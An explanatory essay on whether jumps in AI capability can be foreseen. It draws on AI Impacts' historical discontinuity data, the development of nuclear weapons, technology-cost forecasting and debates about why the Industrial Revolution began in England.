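# Can jumps in AI capability be foreseen from the conditions that precede them?

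## What a capability jump is, and what it would mean to foresee one

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by test scores, running costs and the length of the tasks that a system can finish. A capability jump is an advance that puts performance well above the earlier trend. Whether anyone can foresee such a jump from conditions observable beforehand is unsettled. The question draws on the history of technology, economics and experiments with AI models. Economic historians have long debated a similar question about whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable or a stroke of luck.

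Whether jumps can be foreseen affects how much warning a society gets. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which years of AI progress happen within months. Governments and companies would then have less time to avoid dangers, for instance by agreeing to forgo a capability, and less time to adapt to the dangers that remained. The lack of time would matter most where defence depends on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and inject it. They argue that preparations have to be in place beforehand because ordinary policymaking could not keep pace. The more than twenty authors, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, present the acceleration as a possibility that deserves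 attention and are very uncertain whether it will happen.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stall, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. If governments could reliably tell beforehand which of these would happen, the dilemma would be much less severe.

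### Models, compute and benchmarks

A model here is a computer program that has learned from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods took 100 units of compute to reach some score and this year's take 50, the methods have become twice as efficient.

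A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models from different dates. Benchmark scores depend on more than training compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have also raised performance by refining models after the initial training and by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

### Jumps and takeoffs

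A jump is a single step, whereas a takeoff is a lasting rise in the growth rate of an economy or of AI capability. Suppose that scores in two fields have long risen by 10 points a year. In the first field, a new method raises the score by 150 points in a single year, after which the old pace returns. In the second, the pace doubles to 20 points a year and stays there. After fourteen years both fields have gained 280 points, and from then on the second pulls steadily ahead. An observer would notice the jump at once, but the takeoff would at first look like a couple of good years.

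A jump and a faster rate of growth can arrive together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) writes that the first great Egyptian pyramid's leap in height seems to have started a faster rate of growth, and that this pattern is common.

Many writers on AI use "fast" and "discontinuous" as if they meant the same thing. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, separates the two. It treats continuity as a measure of surprise, so very fast growth can still be continuous if people can extrapolate its curve. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* reports a similar confusion over "hard takeoff". Some people use the phrase for a sudden jump from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel named "sudden emergence", and others use it for an explosive period after such systems exist. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress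 around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities) argues that AI improving AI would involve no strict discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that sufficiently rapid growth would still feel much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

Economists used the term "take-off" before it was applied to AI. The American economic historian W. W. Rostow brought it into the study of growth, and *Historical growth modelling* traces the idea to a book he published in 1952. The best-known version is in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1960), which describes take-off as the short interval after which growth becomes a society's normal condition, and places a stage of "preconditions" before it.

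Historians have disputed the scheme, but its vocabulary is useful. A precondition is a circumstance, observable before a takeoff, that someone claims made the takeoff possible or likely. Making a takeoff possible is very different from making it likely. Rostow thought an effective centralised state was almost universally necessary for takeoff, but a necessary condition can hold for a very long time without a takeoff following. Its absence would be good evidence that no takeoff is near, but its presence is little help in predicting when one will happen.

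An event is contingent if small differences beforehand could easily have prevented it, or made it happen much later or elsewhere. It is inevitable if the process at work was bound to produce it sooner or later, though not necessarily at a knowable date. An inevitable event can therefore still be hard to forecast. Suppose that in each year an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening if it has not happened already, which is called a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent. The chance that it happens within thirty years is about 96 per cent, and over a long enough period it is practically certain. But however long people have waited, the best available forecast for the next year is still 10 per cent. A contingent event may become quite easy to predict once the accident that leads to it has occurred.

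### Measuring a discontinuity

"Well above the trend" needs a number. The research group AI Impacts supplied one for its study of past technologies, and this number, the discontinuity, expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. The researcher picks a metric, collects the record values and their dates, and estimates the rate of progress up to the last reading. The new reading then goes into a short sum:

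discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ expected progress per year − years since the last reading

In AI Impacts' example, a metric was last measured at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a development took it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years, which is how far ahead of its trend the metric was.

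Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero years. It has only caught up with its trend. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years substantial and those of at least a hundred large. It calls a discontinuity robust when a researcher judges that the new data point clearly departs from an established trend. A scattered or sparse record cannot give a robust result, since almost any new data point would miss a line drawn through it.

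The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on the shape assumed for the trend, even when the data are the same. The example above assumes linear growth, in which the metric gains the same amount every year. If growth is instead exponential, the metric grows by a constant percentage, and 2 units a year at 600 units is a third of a per cent. Going from 600 to 800 then takes about 86 years, and the discontinuity shrinks to 81 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the metric gets larger, so the fitted curve becomes infinite at a finite date. A simple hyperbola that passes through 600 at 2 units a year reaches 800 in 75 years, which leaves a discontinuity of 70 years.

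In real records, the choice of trend can change the size of a jump much more than that. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was several times heavier than any ship before it. Grace had no long record for ships in general, so she used the largest Royal Navy warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend in their size, but 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that the warships show eleven jumps in tonnage and six in weight against the usual trends, but none against a hyperbolic trend.

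A curve can fit the past closely and still predict the next twenty years badly. The hyperbola pointed to ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, but according to Grace, on many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The hyperbola's fit to past data therefore doesn't show that it was the right trend or that the *Great Eastern* was no surprise. AI Impacts leaves the choice between curves to the researcher's judgment. It expects linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly have another form, and it generally starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising readings in a row.

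The choice of metric matters as much. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a message of 98 words in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts this as a discontinuity of more than two thousand years for a 140-character message. But Grace notes that ships were still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words, so the cable was no advance on a metric of long messages. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness. A model that goes from 90 to 95 per cent correct has gained 5 points and halved its errors, and one of these measures may depart from its past trend much more than the other.

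Applying this measure to AI requires care for two reasons. First, it needs a prior trend. AI Impacts deals separately with metrics that start from zero, because by this arithmetic the first unit of anything is infinitely many years of progress. The measure therefore doesn't cover an ability that no earlier system had at all. Second, a year of progress is a large amount in a fast-moving field. A metric that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold in ten years, so an advance in AI could transform an industry and still fall far short of a ten-year discontinuity. A historian looking for hundred-year jumps needs a different threshold from an official worried about the next eighteen months.

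### What a forecast has to get right

A jump is a departure from the trend of one metric. It can still be foreseeable, because someone tracking a different quantity may see it coming even if someone extrapolating the trend does not.

Foreseeing an advance fully means foreseeing that it will come, when it will come, how large it will be, and what form it will take. A forecaster can get one of these right and still miss the others. Geologists who study an active fault can often say that a large earthquake will strike there, and roughly how large it could be, but not in which decade. The history of AI might include the reverse, an advance whose date someone could have guessed from the growth of computing power without any idea what the new system would be good at.

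A jump's date determines how long there is to prepare, its size determines how much preparation is worthwhile, and its form determines what to prepare. Chan and colleagues give an example in which the form is decisive. If models that can help with biological weapons arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse, the order of the advances causes harm that could not be foreseen from their overall pace.

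Whether a jump can be foreseen also depends on how precise the forecast must be. A government could use a forecast of a jump "within two years" to decide what to put in next year's budget, but a forecast of one "within this century" would be too vague for that.

Foresight in this sense is a probability that someone could have justified beforehand. Explaining an event afterwards is much easier, because the person explaining already knows which event to account for and can search the past for whatever led up to it. Suppose twenty regions all have cheap credit, good ports and literate craftsmen, and one of them industrialises. A historian may be right that all three conditions preceded the takeoff, and even that it needed them. But a forecaster who knew only those conditions should have given each region about one chance in twenty. The forecaster needs to know how often a takeoff follows the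 conditions, which is different from how often the conditions precede a takeoff. Testing any proposed precondition therefore means looking for places where it held and nothing happened.

Once people take an ability for granted, it is hard to recall how unlikely it seemed, and so hard to judge how fast AI is advancing. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which discusses an update to the previous year's safety report, describes how reasoning models, systems that work through intermediate steps before answering, went within a year from a novelty of uncertain importance to something millions of people used daily. Recording forecasts with a date and a probability partly solves this problem. A single result is still weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since an event given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

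### Four ways in which a jump or a takeoff could arise

The signs an observer might see before an advance depend on the process that produces it. One possibility is a lucky discovery, in which a person or small team finds an idea that others have missed and performance leaps. AI Impacts discusses a strong version of this, the proposal that intelligence is based on something simple enough to find in a few steps, perhaps one, with each step bringing a great deal of progress. Before such a discovery, an observer might see little except people working on or near the right problem.

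In slow accumulation, by contrast, many small improvements add up until a system becomes good enough for some new use, or resources build up until a method appears that can exploit them. CeSIA calls the second case an overhang. For example, the world might already have enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems and lack only the software. In principle, an observer could measure what is accumulating, even without knowing when someone would find a use for it.

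Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller or less trained models and appears abruptly in larger or further trained ones. A threshold in training that produced such a jump would lie inside the model. The hope is to find a precursor, a measurable change that regularly comes before the ability and shows up while the test score is still flat.

The last possibility is a feedback loop in research, which would more naturally produce a takeoff than a single jump. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems enlarging the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Signs of this loop would include the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the pace of algorithmic progress. Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies that build the systems, because they use new models for their own research first. An advance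 that insiders could foresee might therefore still surprise everyone else.

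## How often technologies have jumped, and whether the jumps could be told beforehand

AI Impacts devised its measure of discontinuity to find out how often technologies in general have jumped, as a starting estimate for AI. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the brightness of lamps. It found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Thirty-nine of the 88 exceeded a hundred years, but in most of those cases the earlier record was too patchy to show a clear trend, so only 14 counted as both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can set records on several metrics.

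| Event | Metric | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
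| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

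Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. But they followed some trends for only a short time, and may have missed jumps outside that period. On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any given year, so a forecaster who always predicted "no jump this year" would nearly always have been right, but would have missed the jumps that made up about 14 per cent of all progress.

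Neither of the two AI records in the study contains a ten-year discontinuity. According to Grace, AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, which covered just two years, too short a period to establish a trend. AlexNet was important for its method, which other researchers soon adopted but which error rates don't measure. The chess data are much better, giving the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The most visible departure from the trend, around 2007, put the best program four or five years ahead. Two records are limited evidence, and ten years is a high bar in such a fast-moving field.

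### What the jumpy trends had in common

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close each came to measuring the technology's main purpose. A feature is a desirable property other than that purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy comes close to measuring the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. AI Impacts found discontinuities in 13 of the 16 trends in product features, 4 of the 8 in technical features such as superconducting temperature, and 2 of the 6 in product performance. Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend. Product performance averaged 0.3, and none of its discontinuities exceeded a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The groups are small, and Grace points out that product features may be easier to measure.

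A technology can jump on some measure because someone decides to pay for an extreme version of it. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knew of was about one mile. One explanation she offers is that such a gun had been feasible for some time but was not worth building, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. If so, engineers could have known that such a jump was possible, but to predict it they would also have had to predict that a general staff would want the gun.

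The shape of the earlier record also gave some indication of whether a trend would jump. All ten trends that had looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential contained discontinuities, while the twenty with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This is partly circular, because a jump can itself make a trend look inconsistent. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If that quick count holds up, a jump is a useful sign of faster progress to come, but this doesn't help predict the jump itself.

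AI Impacts also set out to learn whether progress jumps more in conceptual fields, where advances come mainly from ideas. The answer would be directly relevant to algorithms, but the study doesn't give one. It separates technical metrics from those about products, industries and society, and does not separate advances in ideas from advances in materials. Grace's summary leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than the steady use of known methods. The continuity section of AI Impacts' wiki lists only case studies.

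The ten events offer at most a hint about which conditions precede jumps. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both closely followed new basic science. In a quick count, Grace found about 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century, so two large jumps is not many. But the study measured the effects of only a few of the other advances, such as penicillin, which caused no discontinuity in the syphilis figures.

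### Watching the right trend

Some jumps came from smooth progress that the record did not yet include. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. It could fly only hundreds of feet, so it did not count towards the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and in 1919 one had the range to cross without stopping. It crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

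The intercontinental missile was an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast to its target. Grace roughly calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aeroplane in the study's record had reached 288. Rockets were also gaining speed faster than aeroplanes. Grace argues that someone watching both could have forecast that delivery speeds would jump once rockets reached intercontinental range. The minimum size of the jump followed from mechanics, and its approximate date could be estimated from the progress of rockets, but neither could be worked out from the record of actual deliveries.

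A poor first version can be another kind of warning. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), which draws largely on AI Impacts' cases, found that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The 1858 telegraph cable failed after three weeks. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

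Rapid improvement usually followed. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months on average for more than fifteen years. People who saw the first laser therefore had some notice of what was coming. Before it worked, expert opinion was a poor guide, since few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Korzekwa didn't test these patterns statistically, and he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. The nuclear bomb is his clearest exception to the rule about first versions.

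### Nuclear weapons

Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extrapolating from the power of earlier explosives. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at over 3,000 years under the other trends its researchers tried.

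Nuclear bombs brought a jump in explosive power because they split atomic nuclei, which hold vastly more energy than the bonds between atoms that chemical explosives rearrange. A kilogram of uranium contains about 80 million megajoules, compared with 4.6 for a kilogram of TNT (Grace 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*). A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Below a certain quantity of material, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Grace concludes that a weak first bomb was not really an option.

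A commenter on her article objected that weak nuclear devices exist, including an American one with the force of about ten tons of TNT. This counts against any claim that the first bomb had to be huge in total power. But the discontinuity is in power per kilogram, and by that measure even a small nuclear weapon is far ahead of chemical explosives. It is unclear whether a weak device would have been much easier to build in 1945.

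How well anyone could foresee nuclear weapons changed greatly between 1933 and 1940. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is known for predicting them years ahead, and *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, introduces an investigation by Grace into whether he deserves that reputation. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year. According to the Nuclear Museum, a novel featuring atomic bombs had already drawn him to the subject, but scientists did not know which elements would sustain such a reaction. An example in the patent used carbon, beryllium and a particle that nobody had observed. Szilard had grasped an important principle, but a physicist reading the patent in 1934 would have had good reason to think little of it.

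At the end of 1938, the chemist Otto Hahn told the physicist Lise Meitner of a puzzling result with uranium, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the missing piece, that the nucleus was splitting. According to Grace, physicists generally believed from about 1939 that nuclear weapons were plausible. There were still strong arguments that a bomb would not work. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more effective at splitting nuclei, but the reaction is then so slow that the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing about as much energy as ordinary high explosive.

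Early in 1940 Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls at the University of Birmingham what would happen in a large, pure piece of the rare isotope uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and that a sphere became critical when its radius was 0.8 times that distance. This gave a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams. They calculated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They also expected the blast to cover the centre of a big city and the radiation to kill people miles downwind.

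Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams, which was far too low. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily the nuclei split. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), nonetheless judged the analysis fundamentally sound. The error affected when a bomb could be built more than whether it could be built. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, and at that rate 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms well over a year.

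By March 1940, two physicists could tell the British government that a bomb was possible, what form it would take and, very roughly, how powerful it would be. They could not say when anyone would have one, because that depended on whether a government would pay for it. The American effort eventually cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace treats it as a coincidence that the discovery came just before the largest war in history, when governments were willing to spend so much on weapons. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, warns that such a process might turn out differently another time.

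The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed widely about how powerful it would be until it was tested, and Korzekwa notes that some expected it to fail entirely. Outsiders had less information, since Frisch and Peierls had urged the government to keep their conclusions secret.

Theory was a much worse guide to the 1987 superconductor. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists understood the accepted theory of 1957 to rule this out above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit. This was not far above the earlier trend, but a ceramic was a surprising superconductor. The following year a related material passed 90 kelvin. Specialists who took the first ceramic seriously had about a year's warning that the old limit might not hold, but they had no good way to tell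 how far the next material would exceed it.

### Whether the smooth curve could be chosen beforehand

Measured by cost per unit of explosive power, however, nuclear weapons may not have jumped at all. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT-equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because it leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

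*Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* records a 2021 debate about how useful such curves are for forecasting AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expects abrupt advances, while Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects more gradual ones. Yudkowsky objected that people find the smooth curves after the fact. They can search through many metrics for one that rose steadily, but this doesn't show that anyone would have picked that metric beforehand. Even a correct forecast of the metric doesn't show what the next system will be able to do. An analyst plotting the cost of explosive power in 1940 might have got the 1945 figure about right without suspecting that a single bomb would destroy a city.

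Gradualists reply that they can say in advance which metrics should improve smoothly, namely those that people care about and already spend heavily on. AI Impacts explains the reasoning with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay so much more for the gun. Christiano similarly expects that before an AI system can do something very valuable, slightly worse systems will be able to do it less well.

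The historical counts somewhat support the gradualist view. Performance proxies jumped much less often than features, and none of the three metrics closest to overall value had a discontinuity. Those three were hard to measure, though, so the researchers could easily have missed one. The argument about incentives is also weakened by the fact that investors can only compete for advances they know are possible. Grace thinks that physicists realised nuclear weapons were possible only after it was worth building them on a huge scale. If AI research contains valuable ideas that hardly anyone has noticed, heavy spending elsewhere in the field won't necessarily make their arrival gradual.

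In a fair test, both sides would name the metric and its trend before the result is known. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent part of their exchange looking for predictions they disagreed on enough to bet.

### How quickly an ordinary trend becomes uncertain

Even a metric chosen in advance becomes hard to predict over long periods, without any jump. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using cost records for 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock whose effect persists. They then made forecasts from successive points in the past, using only earlier data, and compared them with what happened. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the errors followed much the same pattern across technologies. In the simplest version of their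 model,

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the past data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the underlying rate of progress, and it grows faster as the forecast reaches further ahead. Farmer and Lafond also found that successive shocks tend to go in the same direction, which makes the errors larger still. Their method needs a cost record to start from, so it could not have given odds on a first nuclear bomb.

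Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, a typical shock is also about 10 per cent, and the record covers twenty yearly changes. By the simple formula, a forecast will typically be wrong by about one year's progress for one year ahead, about four years' progress for ten years ahead, and more than six for twenty. Ordinary shocks and a misjudged trend would together put the technology at least ten years ahead of its forecast about one time in eighteen over twenty years, but only about one time in two hundred over ten. A ten-year lead would therefore be much better evidence of something unusual after ten years than after twenty.

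## What one Industrial Revolution can show about the conditions for takeoff

Farmer and Lafond could test their forecasts on 53 technologies, but nobody can do the same for the first industrial takeoff, which happened once, in Britain. Historians usually date it to between 1760 and 1830, when machines and factories began to replace handwork in cotton spinning and then in other trades. The takeoff was slow. In *Editor's Introduction*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr cites estimates that British income per head grew by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.5 per cent over the next thirty years and 1.5 per cent from 1820 to 1870.

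### Rostow's preconditions and Gerschenkron's objections

Rostow thought a country could take off only after its farming became productive enough to feed growing towns and provide new industries with customers and savings. The country also needed better transport, banks that could gather capital, and people willing to risk it in business. It needed an effective central state and an elite who believed economic progress was possible. During the take-off, investment would rise from about 5 per cent of national income to over 10 per cent, and at least one manufacturing industry would grow very fast. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783.

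Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, objected that this explanation was circular. According to Gerschenkron, Rostow would say that growth had started because the preconditions were complete, and that he knew they were complete because growth had started (quoted in Crafts, 1975, *Industrial Revolution in England and France*).

Rostow could have avoided this circularity by stating in advance how productive farming had to be, or how many miles of canal were enough. His most exact threshold was the investment rate, but that describes the take-off itself rather than the conditions before it. *Why England?* (Voigtländer and Voth 2006) cites estimates that investment in Britain rose from about 7 per cent of national output in 1760 to 14 per cent in 1840. Investment's share took eighty years to double, so even someone with perfect statistics would have struggled to name the decade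 in which the take-off began.

Gerschenkron's other objection, set out in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), was that countries found substitutes for missing preconditions. British manufacturers often financed their first mills with their own and their partners' savings. Germany had less private capital available for industry, so large banks provided the financing. In Russia, where banks were too weak to do this, the state raised the money through taxes and foreign loans. A forecaster who waited for Russia to acquire a British-style class of investors would have failed to foresee its industrial growth in the 1890s.

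If a precondition has substitutes, its absence is much weaker evidence that a takeoff is far away. Germany and Russia industrialised without some preconditions, but they could buy or copy machines that already worked, and they knew that industrialisation was possible. Their experience therefore doesn't show that the first country to industrialise could have done without the same preconditions.

Some countries met many of the supposed conditions and didn't take off. The Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe by the late seventeenth century, with busy towns and sophisticated markets, but Mokyr notes that it was among the last economies in western Europe to adopt modern manufacturing. By contrast, Switzerland, a fairly remote highland country, had a progressive modern sector by 1850. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, adds the example of Japan, which before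 1868 had high literacy, a money economy and some of the world's largest cities, but few signs of industry. The historian E. A. Wrigley, whose work Macfarlane surveys, concluded that industrialisation may follow a modern commercial economy but need not, and isn't even especially likely to.

### Crafts's argument from a single case

The British economic historian Nicholas Crafts asked the narrower question of why the Industrial Revolution began in England and not in France. He circulated his answer as a working paper in 1975 and published it in *The Economic History Review* in 1977. Following other historians, he tied the event to two cotton-spinning machines of the 1760s, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. His question then became why these "decisive innovations" came first in England.

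One way to answer would be to find a general law that an industrial revolution follows whenever certain conditions hold. Crafts regarded Rostow's stages as a bold but unsuccessful attempt at such a law. Testing a law like this requires several cases, but there has been only one first industrial revolution.

The other way is a regression, in which a researcher compares many cases to estimate how much each condition matters when the others are held constant. Here the equation would be

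date of the inventions = a + b₁ × (condition 1) + b₂ × (condition 2) + … + error

where each b measures how far a condition brings the date forward or pushes it back. With one observation, nobody can estimate the b's or even tell which way each condition works. Historians may have listed some features of English life as advantages simply because England had them, when those features actually delayed the inventions. Crafts thought that adding the countries that industrialised later would not solve the problem. They were imitating Britain, many of the conditions occur together, and there are too few countries to separate so many possible causes.

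The error term covers whatever the listed conditions don't explain. Most historians attributed it to ignorance and assumed that a complete list would show why England had to be first. Crafts suggested that some of it might be genuine randomness. If so, better conditions shorten a country's expected wait for an invention but don't determine exactly when it arrives.

Crafts found support for this in the work of historians who otherwise disagreed. They generally described invention as a search in which economic incentives affect how hard people look and existing knowledge affects their chances of success, but the outcome is still uncertain. British ironmasters, for example, spent about half a century from the 1730s looking for a good way to make wrought iron with coal. In 1948, T. S. Ashton objected to stories of lucky inventors because he believed systematic thought lay behind most innovations,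 according to The Roots of Progress' *Highlights from The Industrial Revolution, by T. S. Ashton*. That is compatible with Crafts's view, since a systematic search can still succeed early or late.

If invention is a random search, the first country to industrialize need not have been the most likely to do so. Crafts compared England's success to a football upset in the 1930s, when the small club Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup. That result does not show that Walsall would have won most of a series of matches. Early luck could also create a later advantage, if making one decisive invention greatly raised the chance of making the next. England might then have been far ahead of France in 1790 even if, in 1740, it had been no more likely than France to industrialize first.

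Crafts argued that England's industrializing first could not prove that it had been superior beforehand. He did not claim that the Industrial Revolution was a pure accident, or that France had been more likely to lead. He also separated two questions that historians had often treated as one, "why in the eighteenth century?" and "why in England?" In 1700, it might have been almost certain that somebody would make the decisive inventions by 1800, but still uncertain which country would do so first.

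### A worked race between two countries

Suppose that from 1700 England has a hazard rate of 1.5 per cent a year for the decisive inventions and France has a rate of 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity neither changes. The chance that at least one country succeeds within a century is

1 − (0.985 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

But England accounts for only 1.5 of the combined 2.5 percentage points, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the first success happens in England, whenever it comes.

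A historian looking back has to reason from the outcome to the advantage. Suppose she knows that one country had a 60:40 advantage but not which one, and starts with even odds. England would win 60 per cent of the time if it was the favourite and 40 per cent of the time if France was, so seeing England win raises the odds that England was the favourite only to 60:40. A nine-to-one advantage would have been easier to detect, because a win would raise the odds to 90:10. But historians also disagree about the size of the advantage, and one win can't settle that.

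The date of the first success is also very uncertain. In this example the average wait is about 40 years, but the first success has roughly a one in ten chance of coming by 1704 and an 8 per cent chance of coming after 1800.

Real hazard rates change with knowledge and incentives, but a strong incentive can exist for a very long time before anyone responds successfully. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014) reports a calculation that the spinning jenny would have been profitable at wages England had already reached in 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built one. High wages may help explain why people wanted such a machine, but they would have been a poor guide to when it would appear.

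### How evenly matched England and France were

Crafts used figures from Rostow's own later work to show that France was not obviously far behind. If it had been, his argument would have little practical importance.

| | France, 1700 | France, 1780 | Britain, 1700 | Britain, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Urban population (millions) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
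| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Income per head grew by 27 per cent in France and 29 per cent in Britain. In 1780 France used more cotton and made more iron than Britain, though Britain used and made more per person. Crafts cites a history of invention in France to show that inventors there came very close to anticipating Hargreaves's spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s. The jenny was a simple machine, so it would not have been very surprising if one of them had succeeded.

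Later estimates are less favourable to France. Rostow's income figures set both countries to 100 in 1700, so they compare growth and cannot show which country was richer at that date. Voigtländer and Voth reproduce estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that put income per head in 1700, in 1990 prices, at $1,250 in England and $910 in France. By 1820 the figures were $1,706 and $1,135. England was already 37 per cent richer in 1700, and its income per head then grew by 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in France. The 1820 figures come after the French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars, which did more damage on the Continent than in Britain, so the 1700 gap is better evidence about conditions before industrialisation.

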